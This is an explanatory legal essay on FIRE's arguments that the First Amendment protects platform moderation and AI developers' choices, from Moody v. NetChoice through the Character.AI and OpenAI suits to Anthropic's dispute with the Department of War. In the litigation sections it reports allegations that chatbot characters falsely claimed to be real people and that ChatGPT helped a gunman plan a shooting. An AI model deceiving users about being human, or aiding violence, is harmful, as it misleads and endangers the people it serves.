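# Greg Lukianoff, FIRE and the editorial rights of AI developers after Moody v. NetChoice

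## Moody v. NetChoice and what FIRE asked the Supreme Court to hold

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power over speech and protects editorial judgment, which is a publisher's choice of what to include, leave out, rank or label. A state therefore cannot order a newspaper to print a reply that its editors do not want. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), a majority of the US Supreme Court applied that idea to social media, writing that Facebook and YouTube engage in protected expression when they apply their own content rules to their main feeds. AI developers make choices that look similar when they decide what a model will say, what it will refuse, and how it will handle a contested subject. Whether the Constitution protects those choices too is disputed, and much of the answer depends on how broadly *Moody* applies.

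The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) reads *Moody* broadly. FIRE is a nonpartisan nonprofit that began defending speech on college campuses in 1999 and expanded beyond them in June 2022. Greg Lukianoff, a lawyer, is its president and chief executive. FIRE's litigators, not Lukianoff, made its argument in *Moody*. Robert Corn-Revere, its chief counsel, and Abigail Smith signed the amicus brief (an argument from someone who is not a party to the case) that FIRE filed on 6 December 2023.

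### Two state laws and two appeals courts

In 2021 Florida and Texas each passed a law to stop large platforms from suppressing what the states' leaders saw as conservative speech. Florida's SB 7072 covered platforms with more than $100 million in annual revenue or 100 million monthly users. It barred them from removing or labelling a journalistic outlet's posts because of their content, and from making posts by or about political candidates less visible. It also required them to apply their moderation rules "in a consistent manner". Platforms that removed a user's post had to give the user a "thorough rationale" within seven days, and users could sue for up to $100,000 per violation.

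Texas's HB 20 covered platforms with more than 50 million monthly users. Its simpler central rule barred them from "censoring" users or posts based on viewpoint. The state's solicitor general told the justices that a platform could remove every post about Al-Qaeda, but not just the posts in favour of it. HB 20 also required platforms to explain removals and decide appeals within 14 days.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include the owners of Facebook and YouTube, and a second industry group sued both states. They brought facial challenges, claiming that the laws were invalid across their range of applications and not only as applied to one company. District judges blocked both laws before they took effect, but the appeals courts split. The Eleventh Circuit kept most of the Florida injunction because it saw removing or demoting a post as a judgment based on the platform's own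 views. The Fifth Circuit reversed the Texas injunction and held that content moderation is "not speech." It relied on two cases in which the Supreme Court had let the government force private owners to open their premises. In one, a shopping mall had to admit people handing out leaflets, and in the other, law schools had to admit military recruiters.

### The brief

FIRE's *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2023) opens by arguing that precedents about shopping malls and military recruiters did not apply, because Texas and Florida were regulating a medium of communication. American courts had given film, broadcasting and cable weaker protection at first and strengthened it over decades. But in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court said it saw no basis for giving the internet less than full protection. FIRE asked the justices to apply the rule it drew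 from this history, that the basic principles of free speech and a free press do not vary with the technology a publisher uses.

FIRE also objected to the word "censorship", which by its count the Fifth Circuit majority had used 145 times in one form or another. The First Amendment restrains the government and protects private parties, so only the government can censor in the constitutional sense. When Simon & Schuster cancelled Senator Josh Hawley's book, Hawley called it an assault on the First Amendment. FIRE called that nonsense, since nobody has a right to a particular publisher. Its other example was the comedians Tom and Dick Smothers, who had no claim against CBS for dropping their show. FIRE claimed that a private company's editing is still editing even when it is unfair, so its argument did not require showing that platforms moderate fairly or wisely.

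The Fifth Circuit's argument about timing was better than its argument about word choice. Newspapers select material before they publish it, while platforms let nearly everything up and remove some of it later. FIRE answered that both are decisions about what speech to pass on to the public, and that timing cannot turn one of them into mere "conduct". It even faulted the Eleventh Circuit, which had largely sided with the platforms, for suggesting that moderation might count as expressive conduct, like burning a draft card, rather than as pure speech.

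FIRE asked for more protection against the duty to explain removals than either appeals court had given. Both courts had used the test from *Zauderer* (1985), which lets the government require advertisers to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts if the burden is not undue. FIRE wanted *Zauderer* limited to deceptive advertising, and strict scrutiny applied to any state supervision of moderation. It added that the duty would fail any test because platforms remove so much content. YouTube had removed over a billion comments in three months of 2020.

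FIRE's lawyers wrote that "the specific features of these two schemes don't matter that much" and closed by asking for a ruling that both laws were unconstitutional. The Court decided the case on whether those features mattered, and all nine justices disagreed with FIRE.

### What the Court decided

On 1 July 2024 the justices unanimously vacated both appeals court judgments and sent the cases back. They did so because NetChoice had challenged each law as a whole, but nobody had worked out everything the laws did. That reason had little to do with editorial rights.

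A facial challenge normally fails unless the challenger shows that the law would not be valid under any circumstances, or that it lacks any plainly legitimate sweep. The bar is lower but still high in First Amendment cases, where the challenger must show that a substantial number of the law's applications are unconstitutional, judged against its plainly legitimate sweep. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, said a court must first establish everything the law covers, then decide which of those applications violate the First Amendment and weigh them against the rest.

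The lower courts had looked almost entirely at Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. They had largely not considered whether the laws also covered direct messages, Gmail's filters, customer reviews on Etsy, payments on Venmo, or Uber. Passing on a private message may involve no editorial choice, in which case a state has much more room to regulate it. If enough of a law's applications were of that kind, the law could survive a facial challenge even if applying it to the News Feed was clearly unconstitutional.

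Kagan could have stopped there. The majority went on because it presumed that the Fifth Circuit would otherwise repeat its view that moderation is not speech and rely on that mistake in the new comparison.

The reasoning starts from *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974). Florida had required newspapers that attacked a candidate to print the candidate's reply, and the Court struck the law down because it intruded on the editors' choice of material. The Court did so despite some sympathy for the complaint that a few media empires could manipulate public opinion. Later cases applied the principle to a utility company's newsletter and to cable operators choosing channels. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not make the organizers of Boston's St. Patrick's Day parade admit a gay and lesbian group, even though they let in almost everyone else and their parade had no single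 message.

*Hurley* matters for platforms because they, like the parade organisers in that case, let in almost everyone. Facebook removed more than 25 million pieces of hate speech from its News Feed in one quarter of 2021, a small fraction of what users post. Kagan reasoned that leaving out a disfavoured few is as much an editorial choice as letting in a favoured few. She also thought it didn't matter that no reader takes Facebook to endorse each post.

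FIRE had dismissed the mall and law school cases because they were not about media. Kagan, writing for the majority, said they came out differently because the mall owner and the law schools were not expressing anything that the visitors would disrupt. Under the majority's rule, an order to carry other people's speech raises a First Amendment problem only when the party receiving the order is "engaged in its own expressive activity". This rule is narrower than the one in FIRE's brief. It depends on what a company is doing with a particular function, so the same company can be a speaker in its feed and only a carrier in its messaging service. In a separate opinion, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wanted courts to look even more closely at how each regulated activity actually works.

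A law that burdens expression can still be constitutional. Under strict scrutiny, it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny is milder and requires a substantial interest that is "unrelated to the suppression of free expression". Kagan did not choose between them because Texas's law failed even the milder test. Texas said it wanted to correct the mix of viewpoints on the platforms, and the majority held that a state may not do so by changing what private speakers say. By contrast, the federal rules that made cable operators carry local stations survived in 1997 because they aimed to preserve local broadcasting rather than to alter anyone's message. A state with a different purpose might therefore do better than Texas did, and Kagan wrote that many possible interests relating to social media could pass.

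### Dicta or controlling principles

Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Barrett joined all of Kagan's opinion. Jackson joined the parts on the facial test and the precedents, but not those applying them to Facebook and YouTube or rejecting Texas's interest. The parts she didn't join, which platforms care about most, therefore had five votes.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justices Thomas and Gorsuch, agreed only with the result. "Everything else in the opinion of the Court is nonbinding dicta," he wrote, meaning remarks that are not needed for the result and do not bind later courts. His argument is formally strong. The Court vacated the two judgments because neither appeals court had done the full comparison, and that reason would hold whether or not the News Feed is protected. Kagan replied that the News Feed was part of the comparison the Fifth Circuit now had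 to make, and that the Fifth Circuit had got that part wrong. In practice a lower court is unlikely to defy a detailed explanation that five justices signed, though a later Supreme Court could drop it more easily than it could overrule a holding.

On the day of the decision, FIRE (2024) said the Court had ruled that "the government cannot force social media companies to distribute speech against their will", and Corn-Revere said the decision "makes clear there's no social media exception to the First Amendment". Someone who read only that statement would think the Court had struck down the two laws. On its later case page, *Moody v. NetChoice*, FIRE concedes that the Court "didn't actually decide whether the laws violated the First Amendment" but credits it with "important controlling principles".

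The second account is much closer to the opinion, although "controlling" is exactly what Alito denied. It also matches the neutral summary in the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), which says the Court held that both appeals courts failed to analyse the laws' full scope. In *Speech Nirvanas on the Internet*, Goldman (2024) praised Kagan's opinion as "a rousing celebration of the First Amendment online" but still expected a final answer on the two laws to be years away.

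FIRE's brief asked the Court to hold the laws unconstitutional and to apply strict scrutiny to the duty to explain removals, but the Court did neither. Kagan kept *Zauderer* as the standard for that duty, although Justice Thomas wrote separately that the Court should reconsider it. The Court did accept the core of FIRE's argument about editing. An article of 5 August 2024, listed on FIRE's *Moody v. NetChoice* page, explains how the decision helped FIRE's own suit against New York's online hate speech law. FIRE has since told legislators that *Moody* also protects the outputs of AI models.

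### Feeds that only follow the user

In a footnote, Kagan's majority opinion said the Court was not dealing with "feeds whose algorithms respond solely to how users act online", giving people what they appear to want "without any regard to independent content standards". The word "solely" matters because Kagan accepted that Facebook and YouTube rank posts mostly by a user's interests and past behaviour. Their feeds counted as expression because the companies' content standards also shaped them.

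State courts took up the footnote within months, first in a District of Columbia case against Meta and then in a series of cases against TikTok. In October 2024 fourteen attorneys general sued TikTok, mainly under consumer protection laws, in part over a recommendation system that they said induces compulsive use in children. TikTok replied that its recommendations are protected speech. That defence has mostly failed to get the cases dismissed. Zhao's *TikTok After Moody*, a student note from Harvard Law School, counts at least ten attorneys general who have defeated TikTok's motions. A New York judge reasoned that the state was attacking "the editorial choices of the user", not TikTok's own. A North Carolina judge thought a reasonable person would see the feed the same way.

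These rulings are weaker than one would expect from their number. On a motion to dismiss, the judge assumes the complaint is true, so no state has yet had to prove how TikTok's algorithm works. Several judges also relied on other grounds, for example that endless scrolling does harm whatever the videos contain. And the Illinois court went too far in writing that *Moody* "explicitly excluded" claims of this type, because the majority declined to decide whether the First Amendment protects such feeds.

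The most senior court to address the gap so far took a similar but more cautious approach. California's SB 976 forbids platforms from showing minors personalized feeds without a parent's consent, and NetChoice challenged it. Writing for a Ninth Circuit panel in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Nelson (2025) placed algorithms on a spectrum. The more an algorithm carries out human editorial directions, the more likely it is to be expressive, while one that responds only to user behaviour "probably is not expressive", which goes further than *Moody* did.

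NetChoice lost on the feeds for lack of proof. Its facial challenge failed because it had not shown how the law applied across the internet, and Nelson wondered how it applied to ESPN.com, chess.com and Airbnb. Its challenge on behalf of its own members failed too, because whether a feed is expressive depends on how each company's algorithm works. NetChoice had named six platforms but described how only three worked. Nelson admitted current doctrine may make the facial showing "unrealistic". That leaves individual companies to sue over their own feeds and open their algorithms to inspection, which they have been reluctant to do.

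The same panel was much stricter about a rule that restricted a specific message. SB 976 also barred platforms from showing minors how many likes a post had received. Nelson treated that as a restriction on the content of speech, applied strict scrutiny, and found the rule likely unconstitutional. He applied intermediate scrutiny to the requirement that minors' accounts be private by default, because it had nothing to do with content, and that requirement survived.

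NetChoice's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2025), which asked a larger Ninth Circuit panel to rehear the case, argued that the judges had narrowed *Moody* while offering "no workable alternative test". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group that supported California, thinks the line between protected and unprotected curation is workable enough. EPIC would protect a company that removes or demotes racist posts under its guidelines, but not one that profiles its users and shows them whatever held similar people's attention longest.

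Zhao turns that intuition into a test. Engineers shape a recommendation system through the data it takes in and the objective it optimizes. Illinois alleges that TikTok's system takes in only past interactions (views, likes, shares), with no information about the videos themselves, and optimizes for engagement. If so, the system conveys no human opinion about any video to the viewer, and the comparison with an editor fails.

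Zhao also reports the main objections. The law professor Jack Balkin points out that people programmed the algorithm to maximize engagement, so it serves human goals. Stuart Benjamin, another law professor, notes that cable operators also chose channels by guessing what customers wanted, and the Court protected them. Zhao answers that if "relevance" is a message, then even a feed in date order has one. Zhao also argues that a cable operator could not avoid judging a channel's content, whereas a system with no data about content cannot judge it. This reply to Benjamin works only if the facts are as Illinois alleges. The scholars Evelyn Douek and Genevieve Lakier think the number of algorithms that fit the footnote is "probably close to nil", since every platform moderates. Zhao responds by treating moderation and recommendation as separate systems. However, the footnote is about feeds, and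 a feed is the output of both. No appellate court has yet said whether to analyse them together or separately.

Alito had broader doubts about comparing platforms to newspaper editors. When the Court decided *Tornillo*, editors marked up typescript by hand. By his calculation, Facebook and YouTube each handle about 1.3 billion times as much data a day as an issue of the *New York Times* contains, and they leave most of the sorting to algorithms whose workings they had not disclosed to the Court.

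### Barrett's question about AI

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined Kagan's opinion in full, and without her vote the discussion of Facebook and YouTube would have had no majority. Her concurrence begins with an easy case, in which people at a platform decide to remove posts that promote a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find and delete them. The First Amendment protects that choice even if no person reviews the deletions, because the algorithm only carries out what people decided.

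In her concurrence, Barrett then supposed that the owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it only to take down whatever is "hateful". She asked whether, if a large language model works out what counts as hateful, "a human being with First Amendment rights" has "made an inherently expressive" choice. She did not answer, and wrote only that technology "may attenuate the connection" between the removal of a post and a person's right to decide which ideas deserve expression. On this approach, automation alone does not weaken the claim to First Amendment protection. The claim depends on how much of the judgment humans made before they handed over the rest, and a one-word instruction may leave very little of it with them.

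Alito raised the same worry, quoting a writer who said that even the programmers of AI systems do not really understand why their models decide as they do. He asked, "Are such decisions equally expressive as the decisions made by humans?" In 2025 Nelson cited that passage and set the matter aside, calling AI "a doctrinal and factual question mark all its own".

Both justices had in mind an AI system that sorts what other people have written, whereas a chatbot writes the text itself. The parties to *Garcia v. Character Technologies* have since disagreed about whether Barrett's question helps or hurts the chatbot's developer.

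## Garcia v. Character Technologies: are a chatbot's replies its developer's speech?

Character Technologies runs Character A.I., an app where people talk with chatbots that play characters. Sewell Setzer III began using it in April 2023, when he was 14, and talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, alleging that he had become addicted to the app and that it caused his death. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the suit, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

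The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred every claim. They relied on the listeners' rights of the app's users, meaning people's First Amendment interest in receiving information, whoever or whatever produced it. They did not argue that the replies were Character Technologies' own speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found this odd because it was hard to say what First Amendment role the defendants had if they were neither the listeners nor the publishers. According to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025), Garcia answered that a chatbot's predictive text is not speech, and that the First Amendment would not protect output this harmful even if it were.

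Conway ruled on 21 May 2025, in an *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. She let the company assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer seller who had challenged a law on behalf of the young men whom the law barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that what users received was speech. It had pointed to video games and social media, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the question was how a chatbot, which runs on a large language model (LLM), resembles those media, and that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She was "not prepared" to hold that the output is speech "at this stage".

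Conway declined to decide the question, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* fairly called this a "punt". She also limited the product liability claims to defects in the app, excluding "ideas or expressions within the app". Her examples of alleged defects included the lack of age checks and characters programmed to stutter or type "Uhm".

### What FIRE argued

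A defendant who loses a motion to dismiss in federal court normally cannot appeal until the case ends. Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal before then, and on 23 June 2025 FIRE (2025) submitted an amicus brief in support. Ari Cohn, a FIRE lawyer, signed it.

Cohn began by agreeing with Conway that a chatbot is not a "person" with constitutional rights, and wrote that no party in any case known to FIRE had argued otherwise. The rights at stake belong to the developer and the user, though he left open whose were more directly involved.

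Cohn pointed to the developer's selection of training material, the feedback given during training, and fine-tuning, as well as the user's requests, which steer each reply. He called the result collaborative "but unquestionably expressive". He also relied on appeals court rulings that protect the making of speech as well as the finished product, since a government could otherwise suppress a book by regulating its writing.

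Cohn then cited *Hurley*, the parade case, arguing that choosing training material and feedback alters a model's output as choosing marchers affects a parade's message. He concluded that the effect of those choices on the output "indicates that it is, in fact, 'expressive.'" That doesn't follow, because a drug company's choice of ingredients alters the drug without making it expressive. The reasoning in *Hurley* worked because everyone already accepted that a parade expresses something. Cohn therefore needs his other premise, that arranging words into intelligible messages is speech, and the brief relies mainly on that premise.

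Cohn's argument from defamation is better. Several people have sued AI companies over false statements by chatbots, and defamation requires a false statement of fact. "But if LLM outputs do not constitute speech, they cannot defame," he wrote. In July 2026 a court allowed a suit against Google by the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to proceed, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Cohn's argument answers the claim that output is never speech, but it doesn't show that the developer is the speaker in the constitutional sense. A developer that claims a chatbot's statements as its own will also find it harder to disclaim the false ones.

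That may be one reason Character Technologies relied on its users' rights. FIRE defended an editorial right for developers, although it conceded in a footnote that the defendants had raised only users' rights. It said there that the ruling had large implications for developers too.

Most of the consequences Cohn warned about involved governments. He asked whether a state could forbid AI systems to criticise officials, or make them omit the Tuskegee Airmen, the Black military pilots of the Second World War, from their answers. He also cited decades of rulings that protected broadcasters, publishers and musicians from suits over the effects of their work. In 1979, for example, a Florida federal court refused to hold television networks liable for violence that a minor had allegedly copied from their programmes.

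### From training data to a single reply

Garcia alleged in the complaint that many characters insisted they were real people when users asked. Whether such a reply is the developer's speech depends partly on how it came about.

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn a passage of text into a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. In the first stage of training, the developer chooses an enormous collection of text and runs it through the model. After each prediction, software adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable, so nobody sets the weights by hand.

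Fine-tuning repeats the process on a smaller set of examples that show the behaviour the developer wants, such as dialogues in which a character stays in role. The developer may then have people or another model rate sample replies, and adjust the weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. Developers call this reinforcement learning from feedback.

When someone uses the app, the software gives the model the character's description and the conversation so far. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

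The software, not an employee, composed the reply "I'm a real person". It did so word by word, from probabilities that depended on the user's question and on the character's description, which another user may have written. Fine-tuning may have trained the model to stay in role. Raters may have preferred replies that kept up the illusion, or may never have seen one. The original training text came mostly from humans, who tend to say yes when asked if they are human. The suit ended before a trial could show which of these factors mattered at Character Technologies.

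The difference matters for the comparison with an editor. If the developer noticed the reply, liked it, and trained the model until it appeared 95 per cent of the time instead of 50, that would be a policy about what characters say, much like Facebook's policy on hate speech, even if the model occasionally failed to follow it. But if the same character gives a user its opinion of a minor poet, the developer chose only to make the model fluent and opinionated. Nobody there chose that opinion or knew that the model would express it.

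*Hurley* and *Moody* don't require an editor to have approved every item. In both cases, though, other people had written the material and the organiser or platform decided what to include. A developer makes no such decision when a chatbot replies. Shaping a model's tendencies therefore looks like editorial judgment when the developer intended them, and much less so when a reply is merely a by-product of training. A state that ordered models to praise its governor would be interfering directly with a tendency. A damages suit over one reply may concern words that the developer never considered and would disown.

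Garcia alleged that the defendants "design, program, train, operate, and control" every character. Cohn quoted this as an admission that human choices lie behind the output, but a plaintiff suing over defective design would also want to prove the same thing.

### The dispute over Barrett's hypothetical

Conway found Barrett's concurrence in *Moody* "instructive". Character A.I.'s output seemed to Conway more like that of the AI tool Barrett described, which itself determines what is "hateful", than that of an algorithm that carries out its owners' choice.

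Cohn objected that Barrett wrote only for herself, in dicta, and said only that the First Amendment implications "might" differ. He was right that an open question cannot settle a case. Still, FIRE relies on a part of *Moody* that Alito called dicta, though five justices, including Barrett, supported it.

Cohn's second objection was that nobody simply "hands the reins" to a language model, because people have already taught it how to evaluate things. He therefore saw no constitutional difference between a trained model and the algorithm in Barrett's easy case. He quoted a 2025 Illinois ruling on video games, *Angelilli v. Activision Blizzard*, in which the judge applied the First Amendment because the algorithms had generated words and images that their human creators "intended". That word is hard to apply to a chatbot, because the developer intends a type of conversation and the model supplies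 the content, whereas in Barrett's easy case people pick the message and the algorithm finds the posts that match it.

In one respect, however, Character Technologies is better placed than the platform Barrett imagined, because it built its own model. A platform might rent an AI tool from another company and know little about its training.

Barthold (2026), a lawyer at the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, argues in *AI + 1A* that courts should drop the inquiry into human choice. If "some human choice exists somewhere along the chain", he thinks courts should ask only whether the end product is expressive. Otherwise, he argues, judges would have to measure how much choice went into a Jackson Pollock painting or a library whose owner hasn't read all the books. But Pollock could look at a finished canvas and decide whether to show it, and the books in a library have authors. Barthold's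 rule would also seem to protect social media feeds that only follow the user's behavior, a question *Moody* left open. Lower courts have been moving the other way on such feeds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, reported that in August 2026 a California judge described personalized feeds for minors as a "mirror" of users' own interests.

### Salib's case that nobody is speaking

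In *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston who also advises the Center for AI Safety, rejects the basis of FIRE's position. He argues that when a generative model produces text, nobody with First Amendment rights communicates anything. The model has no rights. Its developer aims to build a system that can express practically any idea, including many the developer has never considered or would reject. The developer also can't write the weights directly, read them, or predict the reply to a new prompt. Salib concludes that the output is no more the developer's expression than a child's speech is the parents'.

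Salib argues that a chatbot's output isn't the user's speech either, since people ask a chatbot questions to get something they had not already thought of. Nor, in his view, does incorporation make the output protected speech, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. He is concerned about safety law. Rules against models that help people make weapons or attack computer systems have to limit outputs, and he fears that the best of those rules would fail strict scrutiny if outputs were protected speech.

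The comparison with a child is weak because parents do not choose nearly everything a child reads, correct thousands of sample sentences, or sell access to the conversation. Barthold offers Google's Gemini as a counterexample. In early 2024 its image generator produced Black Nazis and Asian Vikings, people blamed Google for the slant, and Google paused the feature. A company that can correct an embarrassing tendency in its model has some control over what the model expresses. Salib's point about unpredictability still holds for individual replies, but it is much less convincing for subjects on which a developer has deliberately trained its model to refuse or to answer in a certain way.

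Salib's conclusion is also milder than his title suggests. He would still give AI outputs some First Amendment protection, because people have an interest in hearing them and use them as tools for their own speech. Under his approach, courts would apply intermediate scrutiny or something weaker, which would leave legislators considerable room to regulate.

### Listeners' rights, which need no editor

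Salib counts law professors Eugene Volokh and Mark Lemley, and computer scientist and lawyer Peter Henderson, among those who would treat AI outputs as their creators' speech in many common cases. But in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), the three put more weight on users' rights to listen and to speak. Barthold likewise calls listeners' rights the strongest argument for protection, though he also defends the editorial theory.

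Barthold's best precedent is *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Federal law let the Post Office hold back what it deemed communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee returned a card asking for it. Corliss Lamont wanted his copy of the *Peking Review*, and the Supreme Court struck the requirement down because it burdened the addressee's rights, without anyone having to show that the magazine's editors in China had rights too. Barthold adds *Smith v. California* (1959), in which the Court refused to hold a bookseller responsible for the contents of every book in the shop. Such liability would have led the bookseller to stock fewer books, leaving the public with less to read. Barthold uses the case to answer the objection that listeners have a right only to whatever remains after the government has regulated the source.

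The *Peking Review* had human authors, and Barthold acknowledges that the Court has sometimes described the right to hear as the counterpart of someone's right to speak, but he replies that the Court has also valued information for its own sake. So Salib and Barthold agree that people have a protected interest in what chatbots write. They disagree about how strong that interest is, and Barthold expects most of the current proposals to face strict scrutiny and fail.

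Conway accepted that the company could invoke its users' right to receive speech, but then used Barrett's question about whether a human speaker had made an expressive choice. This is the most vulnerable part of her reasoning, because if the right belongs to the users, it is not obvious why the speaker's choice should matter.

Listeners' rights would give a company little help in challenging a government order to remove a safeguard, because users would receive more information without it. The company would need to show that its chatbot's refusals were the company's own speech, and it would need the comparison with an editor to do so.

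### The failed appeal and the suits against OpenAI

In early July 2025 Conway rejected four proposed amicus briefs, presumably including FIRE's, as unhelpful in deciding whether to allow an appeal, according to Mealey's *Judge Won't Consider Amicus Briefs In Deciding AI Speech Appeal Certification* (2025). She then refused to allow the appeal. Cohn had described the speech issue as a purely legal question that might end the case. Conway thought that the case would continue even if the appeals court reversed her, and that the appeals court would have to examine the factual allegations, as MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025) reported. She was probably right that the case would continue, since a claim about missing age checks doesn't depend on whether a reply is speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the order.

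The question now arises in suits against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued the company in San Francisco and blamed "deliberate design choices". In October 2026 Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal advocacy group, announced three more suits there, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In April 2026 a federal judge let another case proceed, this one over a man who killed his mother and himself, but the ruling concerned overlapping state lawsuits, not speech, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

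The speech defence is most visible in a case over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, in a Florida federal court on 10 May 2026, alleging that ChatGPT helped Ikner plan the attack. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, the complaint says that he asked about the busiest times at the student union, and that OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. Cross (2026), in *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*, reported that a survivor, Reese Gourley, filed a separate suit in August.

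Joshi's complaints that ChatGPT gave harmful answers and that OpenAI should have alerted someone raise different speech problems. The first is about content, but the second is about what the company did with information it held, so comparing OpenAI to an editor helps little with it. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit because it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has responded that OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reported. The two sides were still arguing over dismissal in the autumn of 2026. If the judge accepts OpenAI's argument about duty, the case could end without a ruling on speech.

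In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, who was already suing OpenAI, asked for an emergency order to stop the company's model development, according to *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* (Bonifacic, 2026). If training a model is part of making speech, as Cohn argued in *Garcia*, Florida would need a much stronger justification for that order than Joshi needs for damages.

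## Anthropic v. Department of War: are a model's safeguards editorial choices?

Anthropic sells US national security agencies a version of its Claude models called Claude Gov. It refuses less often than the civilian version, for example when users give it classified documents. But Anthropic's terms barred the agencies from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which would pick and attack targets with no human involved. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, used Claude Gov on those terms, and in July 2025 it included Anthropic in a $200 million AI contract.

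On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience accede", as Fortune (2026) reported. On 27 February Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of the department's supply chain. He made the designation formal on 3 March under two laws, one of which is aimed at an "adversary" that might sabotage or subvert military systems. Anthropic challenged the designation under that law in a federal court in California on 9 March, and challenged the designation under the other law in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit.

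Anthropic could claim First Amendment protection for its safeguards only if they were its own expression. It could not rely on listeners' rights, which Character Technologies had invoked in *Garcia*.

### What Lukianoff and the coalition argued

Lukianoff responded on 3 March in his newsletter, *The Eternally Radical Idea*, with an essay called *The Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum and the case for the 'separation of power and truth'*. He described Claude as a system that "talks, explains, summarizes, argues, and refuses" and that "sits in the middle of human inquiry". As the title suggests, he objected to officials using state power over a system people rely on to find out what is true. He listed refusing alongside explaining and arguing, which makes an order to stop refusing an order about speech. He left out everything Claude does besides talking, some of which also interested the Pentagon.

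A week later, Lukianoff was a guest on *Ep. 265* (2026) of FIRE's podcast So to Speak, which opened with the dispute. The other guests were Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and Mike Godwin, the first staff counsel of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Lukianoff also signed the Foundation for American Innovation's open letter, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, along with former CIA director Michael Hayden and several retired generals and admirals. John Coleman of FIRE put the legal complaint more directly, calling the dispute a test of whether the government can "weaponize its contracting power" (quoted in Reason, 2026) and warning of both compelled speech and retaliation.

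Those became the two halves of FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), a joint brief with EFF, Cato, the industry group Chamber of Progress and the First Amendment Lawyers Association. The brief quotes Lukianoff's description of Claude. Perkins Coie lawyers filed it on the day Anthropic sued. FIRE (2026) and its partners filed a revised version on 17 June, when Anthropic asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

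The coalition's argument began with the people who make Claude. They choose its training data and write what Anthropic calls Claude's constitution, a document that sets out the values the model should have. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn’t Make* (Özden, 2026) explains that Claude uses the constitution to generate training material, including sample conversations, responses that fit the stated values, and rankings of possible responses, and that Anthropic then trains the model on this material. The coalition concluded that the values are "expressive choices" by Anthropic's officers and employees. It said the same of the usage policy, which tells customers what they may not do with Claude.

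The coalition then cited *Moody* for the rule that the government may not control a business's expressive choices. It reasoned that the government cannot require AI models to run without technical safeguards, just as it cannot tell newspapers which articles to print. Unlike a newspaper, however, Claude writes its own answers. To address this difference, the coalition quoted Judge Nelson's phrase "human editorial directions" from *NetChoice v. Bonta* and said that Claude works only because Anthropic supplies such directions. But Nelson was writing about social media feeds and had set aside the question of AI.

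The coalition then turned to compelled speech, which is expression that the government forces a person or company to make or carry. In *Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag. The coalition argued that making Claude express ideas Anthropic doesn't wish to express is the same kind of wrong, that strict scrutiny applies, and that there is no exception for national security. For the last point, it cited *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), which the government won, but in which the Court refused to relax its scrutiny even though the law served national security.

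The retaliation claim does not depend on whether a model's safeguards are editorial choices. A company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took serious action against it, and that the speech was the reason. Amodei's public statements are speech under any theory. The coalition's evidence of motive included Hegseth's post of 27 February, in which he attacked Anthropic's "ideological whims" and promised a "more patriotic service". By June it had stronger evidence in the Pentagon's formal memorandum justifying the designation, where Under Secretary Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had chosen to "publicly spat" with the department.

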